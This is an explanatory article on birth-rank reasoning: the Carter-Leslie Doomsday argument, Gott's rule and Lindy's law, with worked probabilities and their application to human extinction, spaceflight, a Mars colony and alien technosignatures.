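# Can birth rank or present age tell us how long a civilisation or a technology will last?

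## What is birth-rank reasoning?

Birth-rank reasoning is a family of arguments for estimating how many humans will ever live from how many have lived already. A person's birth rank is their position in the order of all human births, which is about 117 billion for someone born now. That rank is very early if humanity goes on to settle the galaxy, but fairly ordinary if humanity dies out within a few centuries. According to the Doomsday argument, this difference is evidence that should make us think a very large total of humans less probable than we otherwise would. A related argument, Gott's rule, starts from a thing's age instead of a count of births. Both belong to probability theory and epistemology, and neither involves studying asteroids, wars or plagues.

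### The 17,100-year figure

In June 2026, news outlets in several countries reported a result of this reasoning, that with 95% confidence humanity has at most another 17,100 years. It came from Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, a column by the physicist Manon Bischoff that first ran in the German magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft. The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. In Pakistan, ARY News' *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) presented it as a new study and a "breakthrough". In Israel, the headline of Walla's *נוסחת יום הדין* (2026) promised the exact date of humanity's end. In Kyrgyzstan, K-News' *Математики назвали срок вымирания человечества* (2026) said that humanity would, with 95% probability, last another 17,000 years, which turns an upper limit into a lower one.

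If everyone who will ever live, N people in all, stood in a line in order of birth, 95% of them would stand beyond the first twentieth. If you are one of them, your rank is more than N/20, so N is less than 20 times your rank. If your rank is 117 billion, the number of people born so far, N is less than 2.34 trillion. That leaves fewer than 2.223 trillion births to come. At 130 million births a year, roughly the average of the past four decades, they would run out within 17,100 years.

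Some of those inputs are uncertain. The 117 billion figure comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), an American demographic institute. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth* describes the calculation as "part science and part art", because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human past. A simpler model in Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which starts with two people 50,000 years ago, gives slightly more than 93 billion. Using that figure lowers the limit to about 13,600 years.

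The birth rate matters much more, because the argument limits the number of births rather than the number of years. If births fell to a hundredth of today's rate, the same 2.223 trillion births would take 1.7 million years.

The range also depends on the confidence level chosen. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* starts from the same 117 billion and gives a 50% chance that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now, and an 80% chance of between 98 and 7,977 years. These ranges are consistent with the 17,100-year limit because all three follow from the assumption that your rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of human births.

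### Two urns

Whether that assumption justifies a 95% probability of anything is a separate question, and an example with balls instead of people helps show why. *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), describes two urns that look alike. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin decides which urn you get. You draw a ball from it at random, and the ball is number 7.

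Your prior is the probability you gave each urn before the draw, which was one half. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Here, the likelihood of drawing the 7 is one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one. To apply Bayes's rule, you multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives you the posterior, your probability after the evidence, which is 99.999% for the small urn.

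That answer depends partly on the coin, which set the prior probability of each urn. Suppose a lottery had chosen the urn instead, and picked the small one only once in a million times. Drawing the 7 would still multiply the odds on the small urn by 100,000, but because those odds started so low, the posterior probability of the small urn would be only about 9%.

### The Carter-Leslie argument

The standard version of the Doomsday argument takes its name from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. It treats human history as the urn and your birth rank as the number on the ball. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, gives a clear statement of it, which comes to four steps:

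1. Give each possible total number of humans, N, a prior probability. Use everything you know about nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and the prospects for space settlement, but leave your birth rank out.
2. Treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If the total is N, your chance of having any particular rank from 1 to N is 1/N.
3. Bring in your actual rank, r, which is about 117 billion. Any total smaller than r drops out.
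4. Multiply the prior of each remaining total by its likelihood, 1/N, and rescale.

In symbols, P(N | r) is proportional to P(N)/N for every N of at least r.

Nobody disputes step 3, since the total cannot be 50 billion if 117 billion people have already been born. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) separates this trivial correction from what the Doomsday argument adds, which is to weight each possible total N by 1/N. Because 1/N shrinks as N grows, the weighting makes each remaining total more probable relative to every larger one. This holds for any prior, as long as more than one total is still possible.

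Bostrom works through a case with just two possible totals, 200 billion humans and 200 trillion. Say that you think an early end unlikely, and give the smaller total a prior of 5% and the larger one 95%. The products are then:

- for 200 billion: 0.05 × 1/(200 billion) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹³
- for 200 trillion: 0.95 × 1/(200 trillion) = 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵

The first term makes up about 98% of the sum, so the probability of the smaller total, and therefore of an early end, has risen from 5% to about 98%. The calculation is easier in odds. The prior odds for the smaller total are 1 to 19, and the evidence favours it by a factor of 1,000, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 19.

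Your birth rank does not appear in those lines. Bostrom used an older estimate of 60 billion, but 93 billion or 117 billion would give the same result, because a person of any of these ranks could exist under either of the two totals being compared. The calculation's effect comes entirely from the ratio between those totals. Uncertainty about how many people have ever lived therefore doesn't change this result, although it moves the press figure by thousands of years.

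The prior, on the other hand, does a great deal:

| Prior for the smaller total | Posterior for the smaller total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Bostrom reports that Leslie presented the argument as a "probability shift", not as a proof that doom is near. A person who starts out extremely confident in a long future may stay fairly confident. Leslie also didn't see the shift as a reason for despair. People can lower the risk of extinction by disarming or by watching for meteors, and Leslie hoped that a higher estimate of the danger would persuade them to do so.

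Considering only two possible totals oversimplifies what anyone believes about the future. In the blog post *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz, a philosopher who teaches the argument, considers a prior that gives equal probability to every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. After the update, a total of exactly 100 billion is a thousand times as probable as a total of exactly 100 trillion, as the argument requires. But there are far more large totals than small ones, and a total of exactly 100 billion is only about as probable as a total somewhere in a range of a thousand just above 100 trillion. With a birth rank of 117 billion, the update raises the chance that humanity's total stays under 2.34 trillion from around 2 in 10⁸⁸ to about 1.5%. The update has its full effect, but an early end remains improbable because the prior placed nearly all the probability on gigantic totals.

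Schwarz also complains that we know much more than our birth rank. Suppose a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days and now numbers 100 million. You would expect the growth to continue for at least a while, so you would not estimate the colony's eventual total from its current size alone. We likewise know that the human population has been growing, and we have reasons to expect that growth to stop. Step 1 of the Carter-Leslie argument can in principle take all this into account, but doing so is the hard part, and the two-total version skips it.

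### A limit without a prior

The 17,100-year figure also avoids using a prior, but in a different way. Imagine that every human who will ever live says that the total number of humans is less than 20 times their own birth rank. Whatever the total is, the first 5% are wrong and the other 95% are right. Statisticians call this kind of bound a confidence limit. The 95% is how often the method succeeds across everyone who might use it, and that rate doesn't depend on a prior.

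"There is a 95% probability that fewer than 2.34 trillion humans will ever live" is a different claim. It is a posterior probability about one total, held by someone who already knows their rank, and it requires a prior. Of the two possible totals, 200 billion is below the limit of 2.34 trillion and 200 trillion is above it. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 5% probability should now be 98% confident that the limit holds, while someone who initially gave it a probability of one in a million should be only 0.1% confident. Both have the same rank, and both can agree that 95% of all humans who made the announcement would be right, but the second person thinks that we are among the 5% who would be wrong.

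The 95% figure in the press is a valid probability for a reader who holds one particular prior. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's analysis at first looked defective to Kopf and colleagues because it left out the prior and confused the probability of a rank given a total with the probability of a total given a rank. Gott later explained that he was assuming a "vague" prior, in which the probability of a total N falls off as 1/N. Multiplying that by the likelihood, also 1/N, gives a one in twenty chance that the total exceeds 20 times your rank, and so a 95% chance that it does not. Scientific American's column does not mention that a prior is needed. It illustrates the reasoning with two boxes of ping-pong balls, where picking a box at random supplies a prior of one half, but no such random choice supplies a prior for humanity's future. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) likewise treats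 Leslie's shift and Gott's outright prediction as two versions of the argument, but the June headlines presented only Gott's.

### The assumption of a random draw

The likelihood of 1/N rests on step 2, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that step. The underlying principle is usually known by the name Bostrom gave it, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in some group, called your reference class. In the Doomsday argument the reference class is normally all humans, past, present and future, and choosing a different one can change the answer.

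The assumption does not require anyone to believe that a draw took place. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare it to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. You can give each door a probability of one third without supposing that anybody used a random device to place the prize. In their own example, a professor writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them is at the keyboard, and a probability of 1/N for each expresses that ignorance.

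A person who draws a ball from an urn can wait before looking at it. Until they look, they know everything relevant except the number, so it is clear what chance they should give to a 7 from either urn. But nobody has ever known the state of the world, the risks and the history while having no idea where they stood in the sequence of human births. Bostrom tries to construct a case of such ignorance by supposing that our species is one of a million similar species scattered through space and time. You would then not know your rank among all observers, and might agree to treat it as random. The attempt fails, as he admits, because you would still know that you were roughly the 60 billionth member of your own species. It is therefore harder to show that a sceptic is inconsistent for rejecting the 1/N likelihood for birth rank than for rejecting it for the urn. Bostrom calls this a loose end,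 but it seems a fairly large gap in the argument.

Schwarz suggests a test that isolates step 2. Suppose we have built a device that will destroy everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant, which nobody has yet measured, is even, and will secure humanity's survival among the planets for millions of years if it is odd. There are only two possibilities, and the obvious prior for each is one half. But if we apply the self-sampling assumption to our early birth rank, the digit is almost certainly even. Most people will find it hard to accept that they can learn a digit of a physical constant by counting their ancestors. They cannot blame a badly chosen prior here, so they have to give up the random draw or add something that offsets it, such as Olum's proposal that our own existence is evidence for a larger total number of people.

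### Who found it, and who accepts it

Carter had the idea first, in the early 1980s, but did not publish it. The argument spread by rumour and through what Kopf and colleagues call "largely unpublished lectures". According to Bostrom, Leslie heard of it from the physicist Frank Tipler. Leslie published it in 1989, and his is the first exposition listed in Ćirković's literature guide, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen had a version by 1981, possibly also under Tipler's influence. Gott developed his version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Bostrom names at least two more people who seem to have found the argument independently, which suggests that it comes naturally to people who ask where in history they stand.

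Carter has continued to defend the argument. In his 2004 talk *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, he calls the conclusion "rather obvious" and accuses the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had attacked it in *Nature* in 1996, of wishful thinking. He also softens the meaning of "doomsday". If few people remain to be born, the cause may be a catastrophe or a gradual decline in population, which would have to begin sooner than a catastrophe would but could last a long time.

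*The Noonday Argument* (2021) counts the Doomsday argument among the most contentious uses of the Copernican principle, the idea that our position is not special. Bostrom thinks the argument ultimately fails, but that nobody had refuted it when he wrote, and he spends much of his effort showing that popular objections are mistaken. *Scientific American* similarly reports that critics can't agree on where the trick in the argument lies, though they all think there is one.

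There is little evidence for the common claim that most philosophers reject the conclusion, though it may well be true. No survey of philosophers on the question appears to exist. Bostrom reports that most people who hear the argument think at first that something must be wrong with it, while a small but significant minority think it obviously right. This is one well-placed author's impression, and it concerns first reactions, not considered views. He also lists thirteen distinguished supporters, including the philosophers J.J.C. Smart, Antony Flew and Alan Hájek, but the list is based on a personal communication from Leslie, who was not a neutral source. Scientific American's column reports that "many scientists" reject the argument, but gives no number or source.

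## How does Gott's rule turn a thing's age into a range for its future?

Gott recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he visited the Berlin Wall on holiday in the summer of 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West. Since he had not timed his visit to see the Wall go up or come down, he treated it as a random moment in the Wall's existence, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half.

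If Gott visited at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and three quarters remained. Its future would be three times as long as its past, or 24 years. If he visited at the end, its future would be a third as long as its past, or two years and eight months. Gott told a friend that the Wall's future had a 50% chance of being between those two lengths. The Wall came down in November 1989, 20 years later.

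Getting a 50% prediction right is about as impressive as calling one coin toss. But this success intrigued Gott enough that he eventually published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and raised the confidence level to 95%.

### The derivation

Gott starts from the temporal Copernican principle, the idea that we observe a thing at no special moment in its lifetime. He takes this to mean that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the thing's beginning and its end. Critics dispute that step, and Gott himself excludes some cases, such as a wedding, where the guests have come to see the marriage begin.

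Write *p* for the thing's past, *f* for its future and *T* for its total lifetime, so that T = p + f. Strictly, as Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, explains, the lifetime ends either when the thing does or when nobody is left to observe it. The rule then takes four lines:

1. The present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime. So the chance that less than a fraction x of the lifetime has passed, p < xT, is simply x.
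2. Suppose that the future is more than Y times the past: f > Yp. Adding p to both sides gives T > (1 + Y)p.
3. Dividing by 1 + Y gives p < T/(1 + Y). In words, less than a fraction 1/(1 + Y) of the lifetime has passed.
4. By line 1, the chance of that is 1/(1 + Y).

Under Gott's rule, the chance that a thing's future exceeds Y times its past is 1/(1 + Y). The chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has is one in two. The chance falls to one in four for at least three times its present age, and to one in ten for at least nine times.

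By subtraction, the chance that the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past is 1/(1 + a) − 1/(1 + b). For Gott's range at the Wall, a is 1/3 and b is 3, which gives 3/4 − 1/4, or 50%. If a is 1/39 and b is 39, the chance is 39/40 − 1/40, or 95%. The 39 comes from cutting 2.5%, or one fortieth, off each end of the lifetime. At the first cut, one fortieth has passed and 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past.

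The physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the rule, gives the formula for any confidence level. According to Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a confidence of c, written as a fraction, puts the future between (1 − c)/(1 + c) and (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the past. For the Wall in 1969 this gives:

| Confidence | Future as a multiple of the past | Range for the Wall |
|---|---|---|
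| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 2 years 8 months to 24 years |
| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 11 months to 72 years |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 2½ months to 312 years |
| 99% | 1/199 to 199 | 15 days to 1,592 years |

At 95% confidence, Gott could have told his friend only that the Wall would probably last until the autumn and be gone by 2281.

Caves objects to Gott's next step, which takes the thing's known age and treats the same percentage as a probability about that particular thing's future. That step needs a prior, as does the press figure for humanity.

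### One limit or two

All the ranges in the table are two-sided, with an equal chance of error at each end. A one-sided limit puts the whole chance of error at one end. Setting 1/(1 + Y) equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of Y = 19, so Gott could have said with 95% confidence that the Wall had less than 152 years left. Setting it equal to 95% gives a 95% lower limit of Y = 1/19, or about five months for the Wall. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right is only 90%.

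The figure of 17,100 years reported in the press is a one-sided 95% limit. The two-sided 95% range for the same birth rank is 3 billion to 4.56 trillion further births, which would take between 23 and 35,100 years at the same birth rate. The upper end of this range is about twice the press figure, although the data and the confidence level are the same.

### Births, trams and house numbers

The derivation is the same for births as for years. If the total number of humans replaces the lifetime and your birth rank replaces the age, the chance that the total exceeds (1 + Y) times your rank is again 1/(1 + Y). Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, describes this as measuring time on a "population clock" that advances by one unit with each birth. He thinks the rule needs such a clock for humanity because the population has grown, and a randomly chosen human is more likely to live in a century with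 many people than in one with few.

Our species is about 200,000 years old, so counting years gives a 95% upper limit of 7.8 million more years, while counting births gives 35,100. Unless the birth rate is constant, the two methods also make conflicting assumptions, because you can't be equally likely to live in any year of human history and equally likely to have any place in the order of births.

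An older puzzle, which Gott takes from a 1939 textbook by Harold Jeffreys, applies the same arithmetic to a count instead of an age. A traveller arrives in a foreign town of unknown size, where the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and the first tram he sees is number 100. How many trams does the town have? Jeffreys answers that there is a 50% chance of at least 200 and a 10% chance of at least 1,000, which matches Gott's rule when Y is 1 and when Y is 9.

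In *The Lindy Effect*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023) applies the same reasoning to house numbers. If you pick a random house on a street and it is number n, your median estimate for the number of houses on the street should be 2n. If the house is number 30, you should think there is an even chance that the street has more than 60. This works if you know nothing about streets. But if you know that few streets in the town have more than 200 houses, and you find number 150, you should guess well below 300.

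### Lindy's law

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot separately proposed a similar rule in 1982, that a person will on average produce as much work in the future as they have so far. He called this Lindy's law, after a 1964 anecdote about the regulars at Lindy's delicatessen and the careers of comedians. In his book *Antifragile* (2012), the writer Nassim Taleb extended the idea to things that do not perish naturally, such as books and technologies. On his account, a book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40, and if it survives ten more years, it can then be expected to last another 50.

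A thing's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in the next short period, given that it still exists. Lindy's law needs this rate to fall with age, at least as an observer estimates it, so the law doesn't fit people or radioactive atoms. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) points out that a person's hazard rate rises with age, while an atom's stays constant, so an old atom has the same prospects as a new one. Under Gott's rule, the estimated rate falls with age. An eight-year-old thing has a one in nine chance of ending within the next year, and an 80-year-old thing has a one in 81 chance.

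In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland imagine a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers last. A stopwatch beside each geyser shows that one has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. You would hardly be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but you would be amazed if the second did, so it seems natural to expect the second to last longer. Gott's 95% ranges are 15 seconds to six and a half hours for the first geyser and three months to 390 years for the second, so they do not overlap. Monton and Kierland disagree with parts of Gott's argument, but they defend the view that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely.

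### Median and mean

Lindy's law has no agreed definition. Ord finds a broad version, in which expected remaining life merely grows with age, and two narrow ones. In one narrow version the mean remaining life equals the present age, and in the other the median does. No distribution of lifetimes can satisfy both narrow versions at every age.

Gott's rule gives the median version, since a thing has an even chance of lasting as long again. Its mean is infinite. To see why, take the eight-year-old Wall and divide its possible total lifetimes into bands, each twice as long as the one before:

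- 8 to 16 years has probability 1/2, and adds at least 8 × 1/2 = 4 years to the mean
- 16 to 32 years has probability 1/4, and adds at least 16 × 1/4 = 4 years
- 32 to 64 years has probability 1/8, and adds at least 32 × 1/8 = 4 years

The bands go on forever and each adds at least another four years, so the sum has no limit. Under Gott's rule, half of things have less time left than their present age, and the rest can last so much longer that no finite average exists, so it is wrong to say that things last as long again on average.

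You can make the mean finite by imposing a cut-off, but its value then depends on the cut-off. If you count every future of more than 1,000 years as exactly 1,000, the Wall's mean remaining life in 1969 was about 39 years. With a cut-off of a million years, it was about 94. The median is eight years in both cases. Ord's worry about an infinite mean is that it depends entirely on durations far longer than any for which we have evidence. He doesn't regard it as physically absurd, because a mean is only a summary of a distribution.

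The mean remaining life can equal the age only if the chance of very long lifetimes falls faster than it does under Gott's rule. Cook uses Pareto distributions, in which the chance that the future exceeds Y times the past is 1/(1 + Y) raised to some power, the exponent. Gott's rule has an exponent of 1. When the exponent is greater than 1, the mean remaining life is the age divided by the exponent minus 1, so it equals the age only when the exponent is 2. Taleb uses an exponent of 2 in his technical *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy* (2011) and concludes that a ten-year-old technology can be expected to last another ten years.

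But an exponent of 2 also lowers the chance of lasting as long again from a half to a quarter. It cuts the upper end of the two-sided 95% range from 39 times the age to about 5.3 times, which for the Wall means 43 years instead of 312. Combining Gott's range with the claim that things last as long again on average therefore mixes two distributions.

### What can produce a Lindy effect

Taleb explains the Lindy effect by saying that some things are "antifragile" and grow more robust under stress, as an institution might by learning from its crises. Ord accepts that this can produce the effect, but he shows that several other mechanisms can too, and in most of them the thing itself never improves.

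One cause of a falling hazard rate is winnowing. In a mixed population the fragile members fail early, so the survivors are mostly ones that were robust all along. Each radioactive isotope has a constant hazard rate, but a mixture of isotopes has a falling one because the short-lived isotopes disappear first. An old book may likewise have stayed in print because it was always good.

The same thing can happen with a single object if you don't know its hazard rate. Ord traces this to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 considered an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. You draw balls one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. If all n draws so far have been white, and you began by thinking every mixture equally likely, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). The run of white balls has a roughly even chance of lasting at least another n draws. The chance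 of drawing black falls as the run grows, even though the urn hasn't changed, because each white ball is further evidence that it contains few black ones.

For a process in continuous time, suppose that the hazard rate is constant but could equally well be anything from zero to some maximum, K. Averaging over the possible rates gives a chance of surviving to age t of

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

At large ages this is very close to 1/(Kt), which halves whenever the age doubles, as Gott's rule requires. The effect can persist even when the thing is wearing out. If its hazard rate rises in proportion to its age, but you don't know how steeply, your estimate of its remaining life still grows as it ages, because the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be one of the sturdier examples. The effect fades at great ages if the hazard rate is certain to be above some minimum, and it disappears if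 the rate rises exponentially, as it does in the later years of human life.

Taleb suggested another mechanism in 2021, in which a thing's robustness drifts at random and the thing ends when its robustness hits a floor. Old things tend to be those whose robustness has drifted well above the floor. Ord also includes Gott's own Bayesian derivation, in which the vague prior alone produces the effect, but only for someone who knows nothing about the thing except its age.

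These mechanisms don't all give the same forecast:

| Mechanism | Exponent | Chance of lasting as long again | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift to a floor | 1/2 | 71% | 3 times the age | infinite |
| Vague prior, or unknown constant hazard rate (at large ages) | 1 | 50% | equal to the age | infinite |
| Hazard rate rising in proportion to age, steepness unknown (at large ages) | 2 | 25% | 0.41 times the age | equal to the age |

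Human lifetimes follow none of these rows, but one part of Gott's rule still holds for them. Suppose you guessed, in every year of every person's life, that they had as long left to live as they had already lived. Ord shows that half of your guesses would be too low and half too high, because each guess is too low during the first half of a life and too high during the second. But you would guess that a five-year-old had five years left and an 80-year-old had 80. The median from a mortality table is also too low as often as it is too high, and its errors are much smaller.

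## What has been predicted about civilisations and technologies?

Gott agrees that records of how long other people have lived predict a person's lifespan better than his rule does. He thinks the rule is most useful for things without such records, and his main example is the human race, because we know of only one.

### The human species

Gott takes our species to be about 200,000 years old, so his rule predicts with 95% confidence that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Adding the years already past gives a total lifetime of 205,000 to 8 million years. A New York Times article on the rule, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000), mistakenly gave Gott's range for the total lifetime as his range for the years remaining.

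Age is the only input to this forecast. Gott also makes a second forecast, which ignores our age and uses data on other species instead. He treats humanity as a random mammal species, and assumes that mammal species have a constant hazard rate and last 2 million years on average. This gives a 95% range of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years. Gott calls the similarity between his two forecasts "sobering", but only their upper limits are similar:

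| | Gott's rule | Mammal lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 95% limit | 5,100 years | 50,000 years |
| Median | 200,000 years | 1.4 million years |
| Upper 95% limit | 7.8 million years | 7.4 million years |
| Chance of extinction within 10,000 years | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The upper limits agree because our species' age happens to be about a tenth of the mammal average. If our species were half as old, the rule's upper limit would halve, but the mammal limit would not change.

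Gott also points out that *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000, both within his predicted range for how long our species will last in total. This is weak support because the range is so wide. On his own assumption about how long mammal species last, about 88% of them would fall within it.

The rule puts the risk of human extinction in the next century at about 1 in 2,000, while the mammal data put it at about 1 in 20,000. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. Neither figure accounts for nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years.

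### Other planets and other civilisations

Gott estimates the chance that humans will settle the whole galaxy by counting people instead of years. He reckons that settling it would multiply our present population by about a billion. You would then have been born among the first billionth of all humans, so he puts the chance of this happening at about one in a billion. He makes the same argument against the claim that some recent discovery has secured our future. If a discovery guaranteed humanity another billion years, nearly everyone would be born after it, and you would be very unlikely to live in the century when it was made.

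Like the press figure of 17,100 years, the one-in-a-billion figure is a probability about our own future, so it depends on a prior. Someone who initially thought galactic settlement was 99.9% likely would lower that estimate only to about one in a million.

Gott is much more hopeful about settling at least one other planet. He compares being born on planet number 1, of all the planets on which humans will ever be born, to boarding tram number 1 in your home town. Jeffreys's formula gives a 50% chance that the town has at least two trams, so Gott gives a 50% chance that humans will settle another planet. The formula treats the number of trams as continuous, which is a poor approximation when the number is this small. With whole numbers and the same vague prior, the chance is 39%. The calculation also gives every planet equal weight, however many people are born there.

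Gott applies the same reasoning to other civilisations. If most intelligent observers lived in civilisations that had spread across their galaxies, you would expect to live in one. He concludes that a significant fraction of observers must still be on their home planets, and that this explains why nobody has colonised us. *Already, Now, We Are Forgotten on Those Stellar Shores* (Corliss, 1993) quotes his pessimism about searches for other intelligences. Gott expected no civilisation in our galaxy to have a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's light. He also did not expect to see a civilisation anywhere in the observable universe that uses the energy of an entire galaxy.

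*Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* (Grimaldi, Marcy and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gott put a 95% upper limit of about 12,000 years on the average lifetime of radio-transmitting civilisations, and estimated that fewer than one arises in our galaxy per century. Multiplying the two gives at most 120 civilisations transmitting at once, which is also roughly the largest number of signals that could be crossing the Earth. The lifetime limit comes from Gott's probabilistic argument, but the rate is a crude estimate based on the several billion years that intelligence took to evolve on Earth. A limit of 120 is compatible with zero, the number of signals found so far, so it gives radio astronomers little help in deciding whether to keep listening.

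*The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal* (2021) considers a candidate signal from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. Humans have transmitted radio for about a century of the Earth's 4.5 billion years. If that is typical, very few planets in the galaxy are transmitting at any given time, and the paper's median probability that a given Sun-like star has a transmitting planet is about one in 100 million. This makes a transmitter at Alpha Centauri very improbable, but it is little help in predicting how long our own transmissions will last. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (2026) derives an upper limit of about 5,000 years on that lifespan from our failure to find anyone, rather than from age, assuming that intelligent life is common.

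### Human spaceflight

Human spaceflight began in April 1961, and Gott has forecast its future several times. In 1993 he gave it between 10 months and 1,248 more years. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, quotes a later version, from when spaceflight was 48 years old, in which he gives a 50% chance that it will end within another 48 years. The table fills in the other figures from his rule and adds a row for 2026:

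| Year | Age of spaceflight | 95% range for its future | Even chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 32 years | 10 months to 1,248 years | 2025 |
| 2006 | 45 years | 14 months to 1,755 years | 2051 |
| 2009 | 48 years | 15 months to 1,872 years | 2057 |
| 2026 | 65 years | 20 months to 2,535 years | 2091 |

Every year that spaceflight survives pushes the median date for its end two years further away.

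People are still flying in space in 2026, and are going further than they have for decades. NASA named its next Artemis crew two months after Artemis II's record-breaking trip (Associated Press, *NASA Reveals Artemis III Crew For Next Big Step Toward The Moon*, 2026). That crew will stay in Earth orbit in 2027 to test docking (Dinner, *NASA reveals Artemis 3 astronaut crew*, 2026). The first crewed mission to the lunar South Pole should follow in 2028 (Davison, *NASA marches toward Artemis III mission in 2027*, 2026).

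Gott wrote in 2007 that the first half of his 1993 prediction had come true, because spaceflight had outlasted the lower limit of 10 months. It had, but almost anyone would have predicted that. His rule gave spaceflight a 74% chance of surviving from 2009 to 2026, while someone certain that it would last for thousands of years would have said 100%. Its survival favours the second prediction over Gott's by a factor of only about 1.35. Counting from 1993, the factor is about two, which is still weak evidence.

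Nothing that happens soon could refute the forecast. If the last astronaut landed next year, spaceflight would have ended well within the 95% ranges from 1993 and 2009. The 1993 range can now fail only if people are still flying after the year 3241, and a long pause would make that date later, because Gott counts only the years in which people fly.

### The case for an early Mars colony

Gott wants a colony on Mars as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth. The colony would have to support itself so that it could survive after its funding ended. Gott told the American broadcaster PBS that the "real space race" is whether we colonise "before we foolishly decide to quit the space program". He thinks we could easily quit, just as the Egyptians stopped building great pyramids and China abandoned the long voyages of its admiral Cheng Ho. Wernher von Braun planned to send astronauts to Mars by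 1982, and in 1989 President George Bush proposed to send them by 2019, but neither plan was carried out.

Gott argues that another 45 years of spaceflight at the past level of effort would be enough to found a colony on Mars. He allows 50 tons for each of eight colonists, plus 101 tons for crew transports and emergency return vehicles, for a total of 501 tons on the surface of Mars. NASA's Saturn V and Shuttle launches had put about 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit in 45 years, and launching that much again could deliver 2,146 tons to Mars. With four children per couple, eight colonists would have 8,000 descendants in 300 years.

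The weak point is probably the assumption that eight people with 400 tons of equipment could support themselves. Gott took the 50 tons per person from a design for a closed habitat in space. One reader of Centauri Dreams suggests first trying to build a self-sustaining, high-technology colony in Antarctica, where the air is breathable, but doubts that even this is possible.

Gott's rule contributes only the time limit. By the rule, a 48-year-old space programme has a 48/(48 + t) chance of lasting the t years a colony needs to become self-supporting. That is 83% if the colony needs ten years, 50% if it needs 48 and 32% if it needs a century. By the same reasoning, Gott's 45-year plan had only an even chance of finishing in time when he proposed it.

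These figures favour starting early, but a planner cannot use them to set a deadline. The middle 50% of the forecast runs from 16 to 144 years. Someone who wanted to be 95% sure of finishing before spaceflight ended would have had to finish within two and a half years, which nobody could have done. The ranges are just as unhelpful for smaller questions. In 1996 Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott was 95% confident that they would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if the team still existed.

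The rule also can't show that a colony would help. It is based only on age, so it gives our species the same range whether or not anyone settles Mars. Gott thinks a colony would make extinction less likely because a single disaster is less likely to destroy two planets than one. His historical examples give a reason to fear that funding will stop, whether or not you accept the temporal Copernican principle. The case for Mars therefore depends mostly on arguments that someone who rejects Gott's rule could accept.

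### Traces of alien technology

A technosignature is any sign of technology that astronomers could detect from afar, such as a radio signal, artificial lighting or industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere. Nobody has found one, so there is no present age on which to base a prediction. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) instead assume a distribution of lifetimes and work out how long the first technosignature we detect is likely to last.

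We can detect a trace only if its first light has reached the Earth and its last light has not yet passed. If traces have appeared at a steady rate throughout the galaxy's history, the chance that a given trace is detectable today is proportional to how long it lasts. A trace that lasts a million years is then a thousand times as likely to be detectable as one that lasts a thousand years.

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, simulated a million traces of technology, with lifetimes of up to a billion years and every order of magnitude equally likely. Those detectable from Earth were overwhelmingly the longest-lived ones, which suggests that the first trace we find will be very long-lived. Balbi and Ćirković therefore recommended prioritising the search for a few long-lived traces over many short-lived ones.

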